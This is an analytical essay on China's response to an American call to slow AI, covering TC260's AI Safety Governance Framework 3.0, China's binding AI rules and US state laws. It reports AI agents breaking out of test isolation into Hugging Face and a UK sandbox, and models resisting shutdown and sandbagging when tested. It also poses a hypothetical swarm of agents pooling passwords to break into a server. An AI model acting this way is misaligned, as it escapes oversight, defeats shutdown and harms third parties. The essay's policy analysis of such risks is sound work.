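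The press seems to have taken the phrase "technological hegemony" from the commerce ministry, which used it about an American government notice on 9 September. A week later, the experts in Qi's Global Times article applied it to the slowdown debate. By then the charge that Stan had attributed to the ministry had appeared, but it came from the experts the newspaper interviewed.

State media had also set a condition for talks that the ministries did not repeat. On 30 August the CCTV-linked account Yuyuantantian accused Anthropic by name of bad behaviour. According to Bloomberg, it said the United States must prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks could begin. Ten days later the commerce ministry offered talks on the basis of equality and mutual benefit.

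The approaching summit probably explains part of Guo's mildness, though he had spoken harshly before an earlier one. When China announced Xi's visit on 21 September, Guo spoke of strengthening dialogue and managing differences "properly", according to the Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2026* (2026). In late April, he had called American accusations about AI companies' intellectual property "utterly groundless" and told Washington to stop its "technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). Only weeks later, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from a Tsinghua University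 research centre. The commerce ministry's outburst also came just fifteen days before the September summit.

Who made the accusation seems to have mattered more. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026), Mao told the American side to stop "leveling false allegations to smear China", then called for more cooperation. She too was answering a US agency. Amodei held no office, and the US president had rejected the slowdown the day before Guo spoke. The Global Times was already attacking Amodei fiercely, and a fierce official reply would have made him look more important than he was.

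Guo also did not address the tension between chip controls and cooperation on safety. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised it with the Associated Press that Monday, asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

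## China's AI safety framework of 14 September 2026

On Monday 14 September, the day of Guo's first answer, the Chinese standards committee TC260 (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity) released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Guo mentioned the framework in his second answer. It is a guide for people who develop, supply or use AI. The Chinese text is 48 pages long and has a full English translation.

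Both reasons Amodei gave for slowing down appear in the framework's first few pages. The preface says that AI is starting to speed up its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Further on, the framework describes models that broke out of isolation to raise their test scores and intruded into real systems outside. It names no company, but this is almost certainly a reference to the break-in at Hugging Face.

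### Who wrote it, and why it came out that Monday

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided TC260's work. Xinhua's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists a data and technology centre belonging to the regulator among the drafters, along with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, research institutes and companies.

The framework is non-binding guidance, so a company breaks no law merely by ignoring it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as non-binding too, and called TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. China also has binding AI rules, and an official enforcing one of them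 could use the framework to judge whether a company had taken proper care.

The timing of China's annual Cybersecurity Week explains the shared date, which could be mistaken for a sign of a coordinated reply to Amodei. TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, the first day of that year's Cybersecurity Week, according to MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024). Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, again during Cybersecurity Week, as Lin (2025) reported in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*. The committee released version 3.0 at the opening ceremony of the 2026 event, in the eastern city of Jinan. It could not have written and translated 130 pages in reply to Amodei in less than two days. Guo was answering a reporter's question.

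The drafters could still have added a sentence over the weekend, most likely the one about recursive self-improvement, but nothing suggests that they did. The headline of the 10 September issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* shows that the regulator was already raising the dangers of losing control of AI and of its use in biology two days before the essay. Guo also didn't mention the framework on Monday, when a planned reply would have been most useful. He brought it up on Tuesday, after Bloomberg had asked for more.

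Chinese television also made the connection. In an interview with Wen for the state broadcaster CCTV, which 华侨网 reposted as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter raised the American executives' call to slow down. China Daily's English excerpts from the interview omit all the questions and don't mention the call. The date was a coincidence, but Chinese officials and broadcasters then made use of it.

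### How the drafters sort and grade the dangers

TC260 sorts risks by where they come from. Inherent risks lie in the technology itself and include models making things up, poisoned training data and chip flaws. Application risks arise when people use AI and include robot accidents and cyberattacks. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

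The grade of a risk depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Safeguards should match the grade. A model that suggests recipes needs few precautions, but the same model would need many more if it controlled valves in a chemical plant.

The framework's three grading criteria work well for most products but less well for frontier models. Two of them describe how people use a system, and a new model still in the laboratory has no customers. Models can do harm during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anyone grading such a model before release would have to rely almost entirely on its intelligence, which is the hardest of the three to measure if the model can hide its abilities. The framework does have a chapter of guidance on research and development, so the drafters don't assume that a model becomes dangerous only after release.

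The framework lists as an inherent risk that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. This will surprise readers used to Western writing on AI safety, but the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it less odd to list a chip embargo in the same chapter as a deceptive model. China's safety framework thus already listed Amodei's main measure against China as a hazard. Losing access to chips is a real problem for Chinese companies, but it is hard to see how it makes an AI system more likely to escape control. Listing it as a risk gives Chinese negotiators a reason to bring up chip controls whenever Washington wants to discuss safety.

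### Loss of control in the three versions

Version 1.0 dealt mainly with risks inherent in AI and risks from its application. It also introduced management of AI applications by tier and category, and a system for tracing AI services. It placed loss of control under ethics and treated it as a distant possibility, as the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) shows. It did not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

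The 2025 version kept the framework's structure but refined the risk classes and added the principles for grading, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Wen adds that it covered derivative risks such as damage to employment, and set out basic principles for trustworthy AI. It also made the loss-of-control scenario more dramatic. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that in version 2.0 an unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence comes before the AI seizes resources and seeks power. Preventing loss of control became one of the governance principles, which an expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

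Version 3.0 adds behaviour that, according to industry reports, models have already shown. Some models refused to stop when told to, and disabled or rewrote the script that would have shut them down. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. The framework places these cases and the break-in under model safety, near the start of its list of risks. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a system and to trust the results of safety tests.

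The July break-in is stronger evidence than the shutdown example, because it damaged a real company's security and nobody had designed it. The shutdown example resembles experiments that the American group Palisade Research published in 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of maths problems. Researchers had set up that artificial situation to see what would happen.

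Other Chinese institutions have been less worried about loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. But President Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", and TC260 uses the same wording in its fifth principle, which now singles out agents as a prominent danger.

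### Agents, open models and weapons

Agents are the main addition in version 3.0, which has an annex on managing their risks. Wen explains that large models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so what they do online now has consequences in the physical world. The framework's chapter on agents lists stolen identities, excessive permissions, misunderstood or hijacked goals, tampered tools, and false or stolen memories as risks.

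The framework's chapter on cybersecurity comes closer to Amodei's fears. It warns that an agent with a legitimate task may overstep the rules, form the intention to attack by itself and carry out the attack without human help. In severe cases, it says, this could cause widespread incidents with no warning. Unlike Amodei, it gives no date and no figure for the damage. The chapter also raises the concern that uneven AI development will upset the balance of power in cyberspace. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, was blunter on 13 September, writing that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Some of the Chinese concern about powerful AI is therefore about American AI, and would remain even if owners fully controlled their models.

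The framework treats open-weight models more even-handedly than Chinese newspapers usually do. It first criticises closed models because a single company designs the safeguards, outsiders can hardly audit them and users can't adjust them. It then acknowledges that people can weaken, remove or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair every copy at once. CCTV's presenter said that the new version also sets "red lines", or prohibited conduct, for downloading and using open models. The framework has no legal force, but the red lines show companies what regulators would object to.

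China already faces this problem. In August Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 got around a sandbox (an isolated computing environment for tests) at Britain's AI Security Institute. Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face analysed the July break-in with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more restricted American models had proved less useful.

The framework has covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons since version 1.0, which warned that AI would make it much easier for people without expertise to design, obtain and use them. It told developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training. This precaution is weaker for open models, because someone with the right data can add it back through further training. The framework's third version also calls for research into internationally agreed rules for catastrophic AI risks. According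 to Concordia AI, China's arms control white paper of November 2025 raised the combination of AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but not the other ways in which AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction. At least some Chinese officials had therefore already considered biological weapons when Guo said nothing about them on 15 September.

### A hundred agents that exceed their task

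Suppose a Chinese company develops a service in which a hundred AI agents repair faults in a customer's software. One agent discovers that the answer to a difficult problem is on another company's server. It tells the others, and they pool some passwords they have come across and break in together, although nobody asked them to.

Before selling the service, the company would have to grade it. A hundred capable agents with access to a bank's systems should rank well above a single assistant that drafts emails, and so need stronger safeguards. The company would then build safety into the design, give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, and test the agents as a group. Li Yangchun works at the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework. In a CCTV report carried by China National Radio (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026), Li says that companies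 should repeat tests throughout a system's life and change them as the technology changes. Outside assessors verify the company's own assessment, and regulators review the results and carry out spot checks.

The framework's examples show how such testing could fail. If the agents recognise a test, they may behave well until it ends. A poorly isolated test could itself cause an incident, as happened at OpenAI. The company testing the agents would need strong isolation and live monitoring before it had evidence that they were dangerous. Wang Zhiwei, of the regulator's data and technology centre, acknowledges in the same CCTV report that regular professional testing of safety guardrails is still lacking and urgently needed.

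Once the service is running, the company has to notice that the agents are exchanging passwords and stop them. The regulator's guidelines on agents, issued jointly with other authorities in May 2026, call on developers to improve how they detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour. According to the guidelines, users should also keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. That is simple for one agent booking a hotel, but a hundred agents may take thousands of small steps in an hour, and no customer can approve them all. In practice the company would have to require approval for a few dangerous kinds of action, such as using a new password or connecting to an outside server, and give the customer a way to stop everything. Since some models have disabled their own shutdown scripts, the stop control must be somewhere the agents can't reach.

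After the break-in, the company would follow its emergency plan, which CCTV says should let it find the problem, trace its source and deal with it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which compares the framework's first two versions, mentions activity logs and restoring an earlier version of a model among their measures. The logs would show which agent first went beyond its task and how the others joined in, and the company could restore a version without the fault. Tang Ning, of an association of Chinese cybersecurity companies, suggests that industry bodies pass on news of incidents so that other developers learn what to look for.

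But if the company had published the model's weights, it could not repair the copies running elsewhere. The framework's advice is therefore weakest for open-weight models, which many Chinese companies prefer to release.

Amodei's embedded evaluators might have caught the fault earlier, during development. China has not proposed anything similar, as Reuters points out, though its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. One advantage of the Chinese arrangement is that the Cyberspace Administration, unlike METR, has real power over the companies it deals with.

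### Does any of it slow development?

The French technology site Clubic combined the foreign ministry's answer and China's safety rules in one headline on 15 September. *IA : même si la Chine rejette l'appel d'Anthropic* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that Beijing refuses to slow AI down but is preparing for a loss of control, particularly over autonomous agents. The article is right about the preparations but overstates the refusal, because Guo never said whether Chinese companies would slow down.

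The framework sets no limit on the speed of AI development. None of its five principles caps computing power or names a level of ability at which developers must stop, and none of its chapters is about the pace of research. It describes promoting innovation as the first priority and recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which officials let companies try out new technology under supervision and tolerate some mistakes. Sandboxes would probably bring products to market sooner.

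The framework could still cause delay. A company might have to hold back a high-risk service until it passed its tests, and the framework calls for timely action against risks to human survival, though it does not say what action. The rule that safeguards must match the risk could be much stricter. Read literally, it means that nobody should build or release a model yet if no developer has safeguards that match its risk. TC260 does not draw that conclusion, but a Chinese regulator who wanted to stop a dangerous model could draw it without accepting any part of Amodei's plan.

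## The Asia Times argument that China already regulates AI

China has binding AI rules for companies as well as TC260's non-binding framework. Two weeks after the framework came out, Madeline Carr, a scholar of international politics and cybersecurity, argued that Americans were overlooking the binding rules. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, published her article on 29 September as *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026), and Asia Times carried it the next day as *As US tech leaders call for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026).

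Carr argues that the American account has a "China-shaped hole". Because Amodei's plan brings in China last, Carr says, the country looks like the "difficult final participant" in a system that America and its allies have yet to create. In Carr's view, China has already built much of such a system, with assessments, filings, technical standards and government oversight.

Carr objects that the Americans ignore what Chinese regulators have done. The Global Times attacked the measures meant to hold China back, but her summary of the plan leaves out chips and distillation altogether. She doesn't want other countries to copy the Chinese rules, and she accepts that the United States may prefer to leave more to the market. But she thinks it unfair for American companies to take the profits while other governments deal with the accidents. Her example is an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access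 to a state healthcare service in Australia.

### The three sets of rules Carr relies on

The first set of rules took effect in March 2022 and covers companies that use algorithms to select, rank, filter or generate information for internet users in mainland China. The rules apply to news feeds and shopping suggestions, as well as the systems that assign jobs to delivery drivers. According to the English text in *Translation* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), companies must review their algorithms regularly, let users switch off personal recommendations, and avoid designs that lead people into addiction or overspending.

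Further duties apply to providers of services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning services that can shape what large numbers of people think or get them to act together. These providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the authorities, including the company's own assessment of it. They must file within ten working days of starting the service, and officials must accept a complete file within 30 working days. On paper, then, providers have to register but don't need a licence. A company that breaks the filing rules gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, officials can suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000).

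Chinese regulators use the term "deep synthesis" for text, sound, images, video and virtual scenes that AI has generated or edited. The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in force since January 2023, cover companies that offer such services and the firms that supply their technology. Service providers must verify users' real identities, review what users enter and what the system produces, and label content that could mislead the public. A tool that generates or alters faces or voices needs a security assessment, which the company may carry out itself or give to a professional body. New products that could sway public opinion also need an assessment, and their providers must file with regulators. Officials who find a serious security risk can require a company to suspend updates or new user registrations.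 The provisions leave penalties to other laws.

The Chinese central government regulates chatbots mainly through its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. The measures apply to anyone who offers the mainland public a service that generates text, images, audio or video. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and, if inspectors ask, explain where it came from and how their algorithms work. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report to the authorities. Services that can influence public opinion also need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. Other laws set the penalties. Where they specify none, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

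The tougher April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply for an assessment before launch and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), the final version dropped the fine and required the assessment only for services that can influence the public.

In practice the system is stricter for chatbots than the texts suggest. Chinese developers have generally waited for official clearance before releasing chatbots to the public. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August. SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document added that February, includes a security assessment of the hardware and software a model depends on. Carr is therefore right that China already checks some AI products before release, and it has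 done so for years.

### Rules added in 2025 and 2026

Carr's list omits the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which have required two kinds of label since September 2025. Users can see or hear the first kind. The second is in the file's data, where online platforms must check for it. Companies submit material about their labels when they file an algorithm or undergo a safety assessment. Penalties again come from other laws.

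Rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a "relatively serious" incident and most other companies have four, according to Huld's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The company must submit a review of the causes and lessons within 30 days of resolving the incident. Fines for failing to report range from 50,000 to 50 million yuan, depending on the severity and the data involved.

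China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to encouraging the use of AI in cybersecurity. It doesn't give developers a new safety duty. The more important change is that the maximum fine rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for critical infrastructure operators, and from 100,000 to 2 million yuan for other network operators. However, officials can impose these sums only when a security failure has had grave consequences.

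China's rules for AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, contain its clearest written requirement for a safety check before release. Regulators wrote them with lonely teenagers and elderly people in mind, and they cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional contact. A provider must assess the service's safety and send the report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Minors may not have virtual partners or family members. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan, for violations that endanger people's life or health and cause harm, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

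### How the rules compare with Amodei's plan

Carr concedes that the Chinese mechanisms "are not identical" to embedded evaluators, but says they "perform some of the same functions".

| Function | Amodei's plan | China's binding rules | Same work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Independent assessors work inside the company with employee-like access, during training and afterwards | Companies assess themselves or hire a professional body; officials inspect public services and can demand technical explanations | In part |
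| Incident reporting | Evaluators report incidents they find inside the company | Providers report illegal content; companies report cybersecurity incidents that do enough damage | In part |
| Checks before release | Evaluators help assess the alignment of finished models; companies agree on safety standards | Security assessment and filing for services that can influence the public; a report before launch for AI companions | Often, but mainly for content |
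| Limits on training | Companies agree on common standards and take great care with recursive self-improvement | Lawful data, respect for intellectual property, and a lawful basis, usually consent, for using personal information | No |
| Limits on pace | Companies agree to limit "the rate of unchecked AI progress"; no figure given | None | No |

China's advantage in outside evaluation is that it can force providers to cooperate with inspectors and give them data and technical help, and officials can suspend a provider's service. But the inspectors examine a service that the public can use, and much of the documentation comes from the company. If engineers ignored a worrying result in March and released a cleaned-up model in June, an embedded evaluator would have a good chance of knowing about the March result, but an official reading the June assessment might not.

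The checks before release are the closest match in form, but they cover different risks. The generative AI measures forbid output that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or contains violence, obscenity or false information. They also prohibit discrimination and protect privacy. Checking for these things would not reveal whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, which is one of the faults Amodei worries about. Zhao, a lawyer who advises on the Chinese rules, similarly writes in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier regulations dealt mainly with content, algorithms and data protection and gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents.

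Content rules could still improve safety somewhat, because a company that has learned to stop its model from discussing banned political subjects can use similar methods to stop it from explaining how to make a weapon. But the evidence is discouraging. The generative AI measures had been in force for almost two years when DeepSeek released R1-0528, the model that did so badly in the American government's jailbreaking tests. The testers probably ran the downloadable model without the filters on DeepSeek's own app, so the result may understate the app's safety. But anyone else who downloads the model can also run it without those filters.

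The July break-in shows where the reporting rules fall short. If the agents had escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou and entered a Shanghai company's servers, the company would have had to decide within hours whether the intrusion met a threshold for outages, data leaks, the number of people affected, malicious content or financial loss. The real break-in did little economic damage, so the company might have classed it as "ordinary", which requires no report. None of the thresholds depends on whether AI agents chose the target themselves or coordinated in secret. Those facts would matter most to anyone trying to learn how a swarm could escape control, who could learn as much from a harmless near miss as from a disaster. An evaluator inside the Hangzhou laboratory could report those facts whether or not the incident caused harm.

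### A model that never leaves the company

A Chinese company that trained a model better at AI research than most of its engineers, and used it only to design the next model, would fall outside the generative AI measures. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutes that develop and use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. The rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis would not cover the company either, because they apply to internet information services, and the labelling measures apply to the same providers. Latham & Watkins expects that internal use and research would also fall outside the rules on AI companions. The company could run its model for years without an assessment or a filing under any of these rules.

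It would have to answer questions about training data if it later offered the model as a public service. By then the model might have designed several successors. General laws on cybersecurity and personal information would apply throughout, but they cover damaged networks and leaked data, not what a model can do.

The best candidate for an exception is a set of ethics rules that several Chinese regulators issued on 20 March 2026. Organisations whose AI activities may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee and review those activities, and outside experts must review certain high-risk ones. This duty could cover work inside a laboratory because it depends on the activity's risk, not on whether the public uses the result. But the committee belongs to the company, and the high-risk activities that Latham & Watkins mentions affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, so they fit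 a companion app much better than a model that writes code for its successor.

This gap is the most serious problem for Carr's argument, because both of Amodei's reasons for slowing down arise inside AI companies. Recursive self-improvement happens in the laboratory, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a test. The Chinese rules mostly apply once a product is offered to the public. China also chooses which services to watch most closely by their influence on public opinion, whereas Amodei would choose companies by how capable their models are. Under the Chinese test, a gossip app with 50 million readers would need to file, but a model that was very good at breaking into networks and had no public users would not.

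In Carr's defence, Chinese officials can do more than the written rules provide for. They can summon executives and put informal pressure on companies, and they may know far more about the leading laboratories than the filings contain. Outsiders can hardly check this, though, and Carr bases her case on the rules. Her point about institutions is stronger, though she could have developed it further. China has a national regulator that has received files on algorithms since 2022, employs inspectors and can suspend services. If Beijing decided to supervise models inside companies, it could narrow the exclusion in Article 2 and give the work to officials who already deal with those companies, whereas Washington would have much more to build.

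On the dangers of frontier AI, Carr cites the September framework, which does discuss loss of control and autonomous agents. She calls it Beijing's "latest set of measures" just after describing the generative AI measures, so readers could mistake it for another binding rule. She then quotes a Carnegie Endowment analysis, which she says describes the framework as an attempt to advance frontier safety "without the need for heavy handed regulatory interventions". That analysis dates from October 2025, eleven months before version 3.0 existed, so it can only have been about version 2.0. It therefore doesn't cover the new annex on agents or the reports of models resisting shutdown. The quotation is also hard to reconcile with the article's headline. If Carnegie was right, the framework was a way for China to address frontier risks while avoiding strict rules, so it doesn't support the claim that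 China already has them.

Carr's complaint about exported risks also applies to China. The generative AI measures protect the public in mainland China but don't mention people abroad who download a Chinese model and run it themselves. British researchers had to deal with Kimi K3 when it got around their sandbox.

Even a complete set of Chinese rules would not by themselves let other countries verify an agreement with China. American officials learn almost nothing from a company's filing in Beijing, and Chinese inspectors must keep the commercial and state secrets they learn. Domestic regulation could make an agreement easier, since each side would know which agency to talk to and that agency would already be collecting some of the evidence. But foreign governments would still need a way to see that evidence.

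### America's state laws

Carr's contrast between the two countries is strongest at the federal level. The Trump administration favours a national approach that she quotes as "minimally burdensome", and it has tried to limit stricter state laws. Three days after Amodei's essay, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. But Carr mentions state regulation only as something the administration wants to restrain, so she leaves out a good deal of American law.

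California, Illinois and New York had passed laws on catastrophic AI risks before she wrote. The laws require leading developers to disclose how they test for such risks, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a magazine article that shares much of her view that China is filling the space America has left. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

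California goes further than China in regulating models used only inside a company. Large developers there must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office. The law doesn't give officials a veto, and companies still assess their own models, but the state would at least have a record of the hypothetical model that only designs its successor.

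The state laws are weaker than the Chinese rules in other ways. They rely heavily on disclosure, so a developer that publishes a poor safety plan and follows it may not have broken the law. A Chinese regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, but none of the three states has set up a licensing system that would allow this. The state laws also cover only a handful of very large companies, while thousands of Chinese services have had to file. That narrow scope matters less if the concern is frontier AI, because those few companies build the models that Amodei wants to slow down.

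Illinois has gone furthest towards outside evaluation. Its law, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor who visits once a year will see much less than an evaluator who works on site. The first audit will also come too late if Amodei is right about how soon a dangerous swarm could appear.

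## How Chinese views of AI catastrophe differ from American ones

Carr's article covers what Chinese officials require of companies rather than what people in China fear. Some of the most vivid evidence of those fears comes from Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who criticised Anthropic on his WeChat blog the day after Amodei's essay. Liu is an engineer who writes kernels, the small programs that make a chip carry out a model's calculations quickly. His post, which went viral, expresses anger at Anthropic but also unease about AI.

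### A DeepSeek engineer's two futures

In passages that Zhang translated for ChinaTalk, Liu writes that AI may push society towards either of two extremes. One is communism, in which machines produce so much that everybody lives far better. He stops there, joking that the rest might be censored. The other is the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game about a city controlled by corporations. A few technology companies would hold most of the resources, a tiny minority would use the best AI, and everyone else would use weak versions.

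Liu doesn't believe he could prevent this by stopping work, so he sees "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He expects to stay employed as a kind of "mecha pilot", steering AI agents the way a pilot in Japanese animation steers a giant robot. But he can choose whom to work for, and he stays at DeepSeek because it publishes its models. He hopes this will make the second future a little less likely.

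Liu criticizes Anthropic most harshly. In what he admits are dramatic terms, he writes that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, though she suspects Liu saw it as a fair reply to what Amodei says about China. Liu's reasoning also resembles Amodei's, since both think AI could give a small group decisive power and both want to keep the wrong group from getting it first.

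Liu fears a company that nobody can control, and open models would only partly solve that problem. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, but running a large model for millions of users takes many chips, so whoever owns the most chips would still benefit most. Openness also does nothing to reduce the danger that worries Amodei, an AI that nobody can control, which Liu discusses much less. If a model tends to break out of its test environment, publishing it gives everyone a copy with the same tendency.

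Liu's post had more than 100,000 views within two days, mostly because of the lines about Anthropic, according to the South Korean site iNews24. On 15 September Liu wrote that attacking Anthropic had not been his main purpose and that the views were only his own. Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai covered him sympathetically. On Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, where many Chinese engineers discuss their work, commenters praised DeepSeek's "inclusive vision" and called Anthropic "techno-fascist". DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to take it down.

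Zhang is worried because the people commenting on the viral post are researchers who have closer contact with American AI researchers than any other group in China, and they are starting to conclude that the Americans are driven only by hostility to China. The commenters are not, however, a representative sample of Chinese engineers.

### Why analysts in Beijing look for a hidden motive

Zhang thinks many Chinese readers find it hard to understand how deeply some Americans believe what they say about AI. At a machine learning conference in Seoul this summer, she told a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years that Amodei supports export controls because he wants democracies to lead in such a powerful technology. The man was baffled that this was the only reason.

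According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing read the same posts and papers as people in Washington, but look in company accounts and opinion polls for the motives of American executives and politicians. She traces this to a conspiratorial way of thinking that dates from the Maoist decades, which leads them to look for a coordinated plot against China and miss both how sincere the Americans are and how much they fight among themselves. Chinese engineers, by contrast, grew up with international conferences and shared code, and believed until recently that they and their American colleagues wanted much the same things. They are furious to discover that some of those colleagues see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

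The part about engineers fits the reaction to Liu's post very well, but the part about Mao seems unnecessary, because people without a Maoist upbringing have also questioned Anthropic's motives. *A社“AI末日”资本黑手被揪出* (梦瑶, 2026), published on 16 September by the popular technology site QbitAI, tied Anthropic's warnings to its share sale and took most of its material from Americans. The main one was Michael Burry, the investor whom the film *The Big Short* made famous, who called the appeal for a slowdown self-serving. Analysts normally look at the finances of a company that is about to sell shares, and Zhang herself says that the Beijing analysts' methods aren't wrong.

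Some influential Chinese commentators had also recognized that Amodei was sincere. Hu Xijin believed that Amodei wanted to remove the risks. Yuyuantantian, the CCTV-linked account, wrote in its attack of 30 August that Anthropic "genuinely believes it is right" and believes that its own safety standards are the world's standards. In the same passage, which ChinaTalk translated, the account described an "American disease" and called the company's lack of self-doubt the greatest danger of all. Ding, an American, had made a similar point by comparing Anthropic to a church.

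If Chinese negotiators think Amodei is exaggerating the danger to make money, they will see no reason to discuss it. If they think he is sincere but wants to set the rules for everyone, they may agree with him about the danger and still refuse to let an American company define it. The second view appears often in the commentary. Zhou Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, a newsletter article of 5 October, argues that the American debate was really about who gets to define "danger" and write the rules, not about the pace of technology. The Fudan researchers at the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance had likewise described Anthropic's concern with safety as a narrative the company built up over years. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, complained that calls for safety were becoming hard to distinguish from calls for advantage.

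Sun is open to working with Americans. In May 2026, Sun wrote in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that the two countries had made constructive progress on AI even as their competition intensified. Someone who wants that progress to continue has a particular reason to dislike a proposal that combines safety with an embargo, because the combination makes safety talks harder to defend in Beijing.

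She Zongming, a columnist for the Chinese technology site DoNews, most clearly separated the warning about AI from the person giving it. His *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳* borrows a story from a Jin Yong martial arts novel in which rival masters kill one another over a secret manual. One of them, Wang Chongyang, arranges a contest for the manual and wins, then locks it away and forbids his own disciples to study it. She Zongming thinks that superintelligence resembles the manual and that the fear of it is well founded. But he thinks Amodei falls far short of Wang, who could end the fighting only because he made no money from the manual, the other masters respected his skill and character, and every school accepted him as a neutral judge.

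The comparison is unfair to Amodei in one respect. He asked for outside evaluators, common standards and eventually an agreement among governments, and did not ask to keep the manual. But an American reader may miss what She has noticed, which is that Wang gave up the manual himself before anyone else had to, while Anthropic kept training models and wanted the chip embargo on China to continue.

### How China read the Hugging Face break-in

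The reactions to the break-in are useful because most came before Amodei's essay, when nobody was asking China to do anything about it. On 29 August, three days after METR and Redwood Research published their findings, Science and Technology Daily carried a long report on the incident. The newspaper had attacked Anthropic in May, but this report used neutral, technical language. It said AI safety research could no longer avoid the question of how to stop agents from amplifying risk by working together. ChinaTalk found it remarkable that a state newspaper gave so much space to an accident that had little to do with China.

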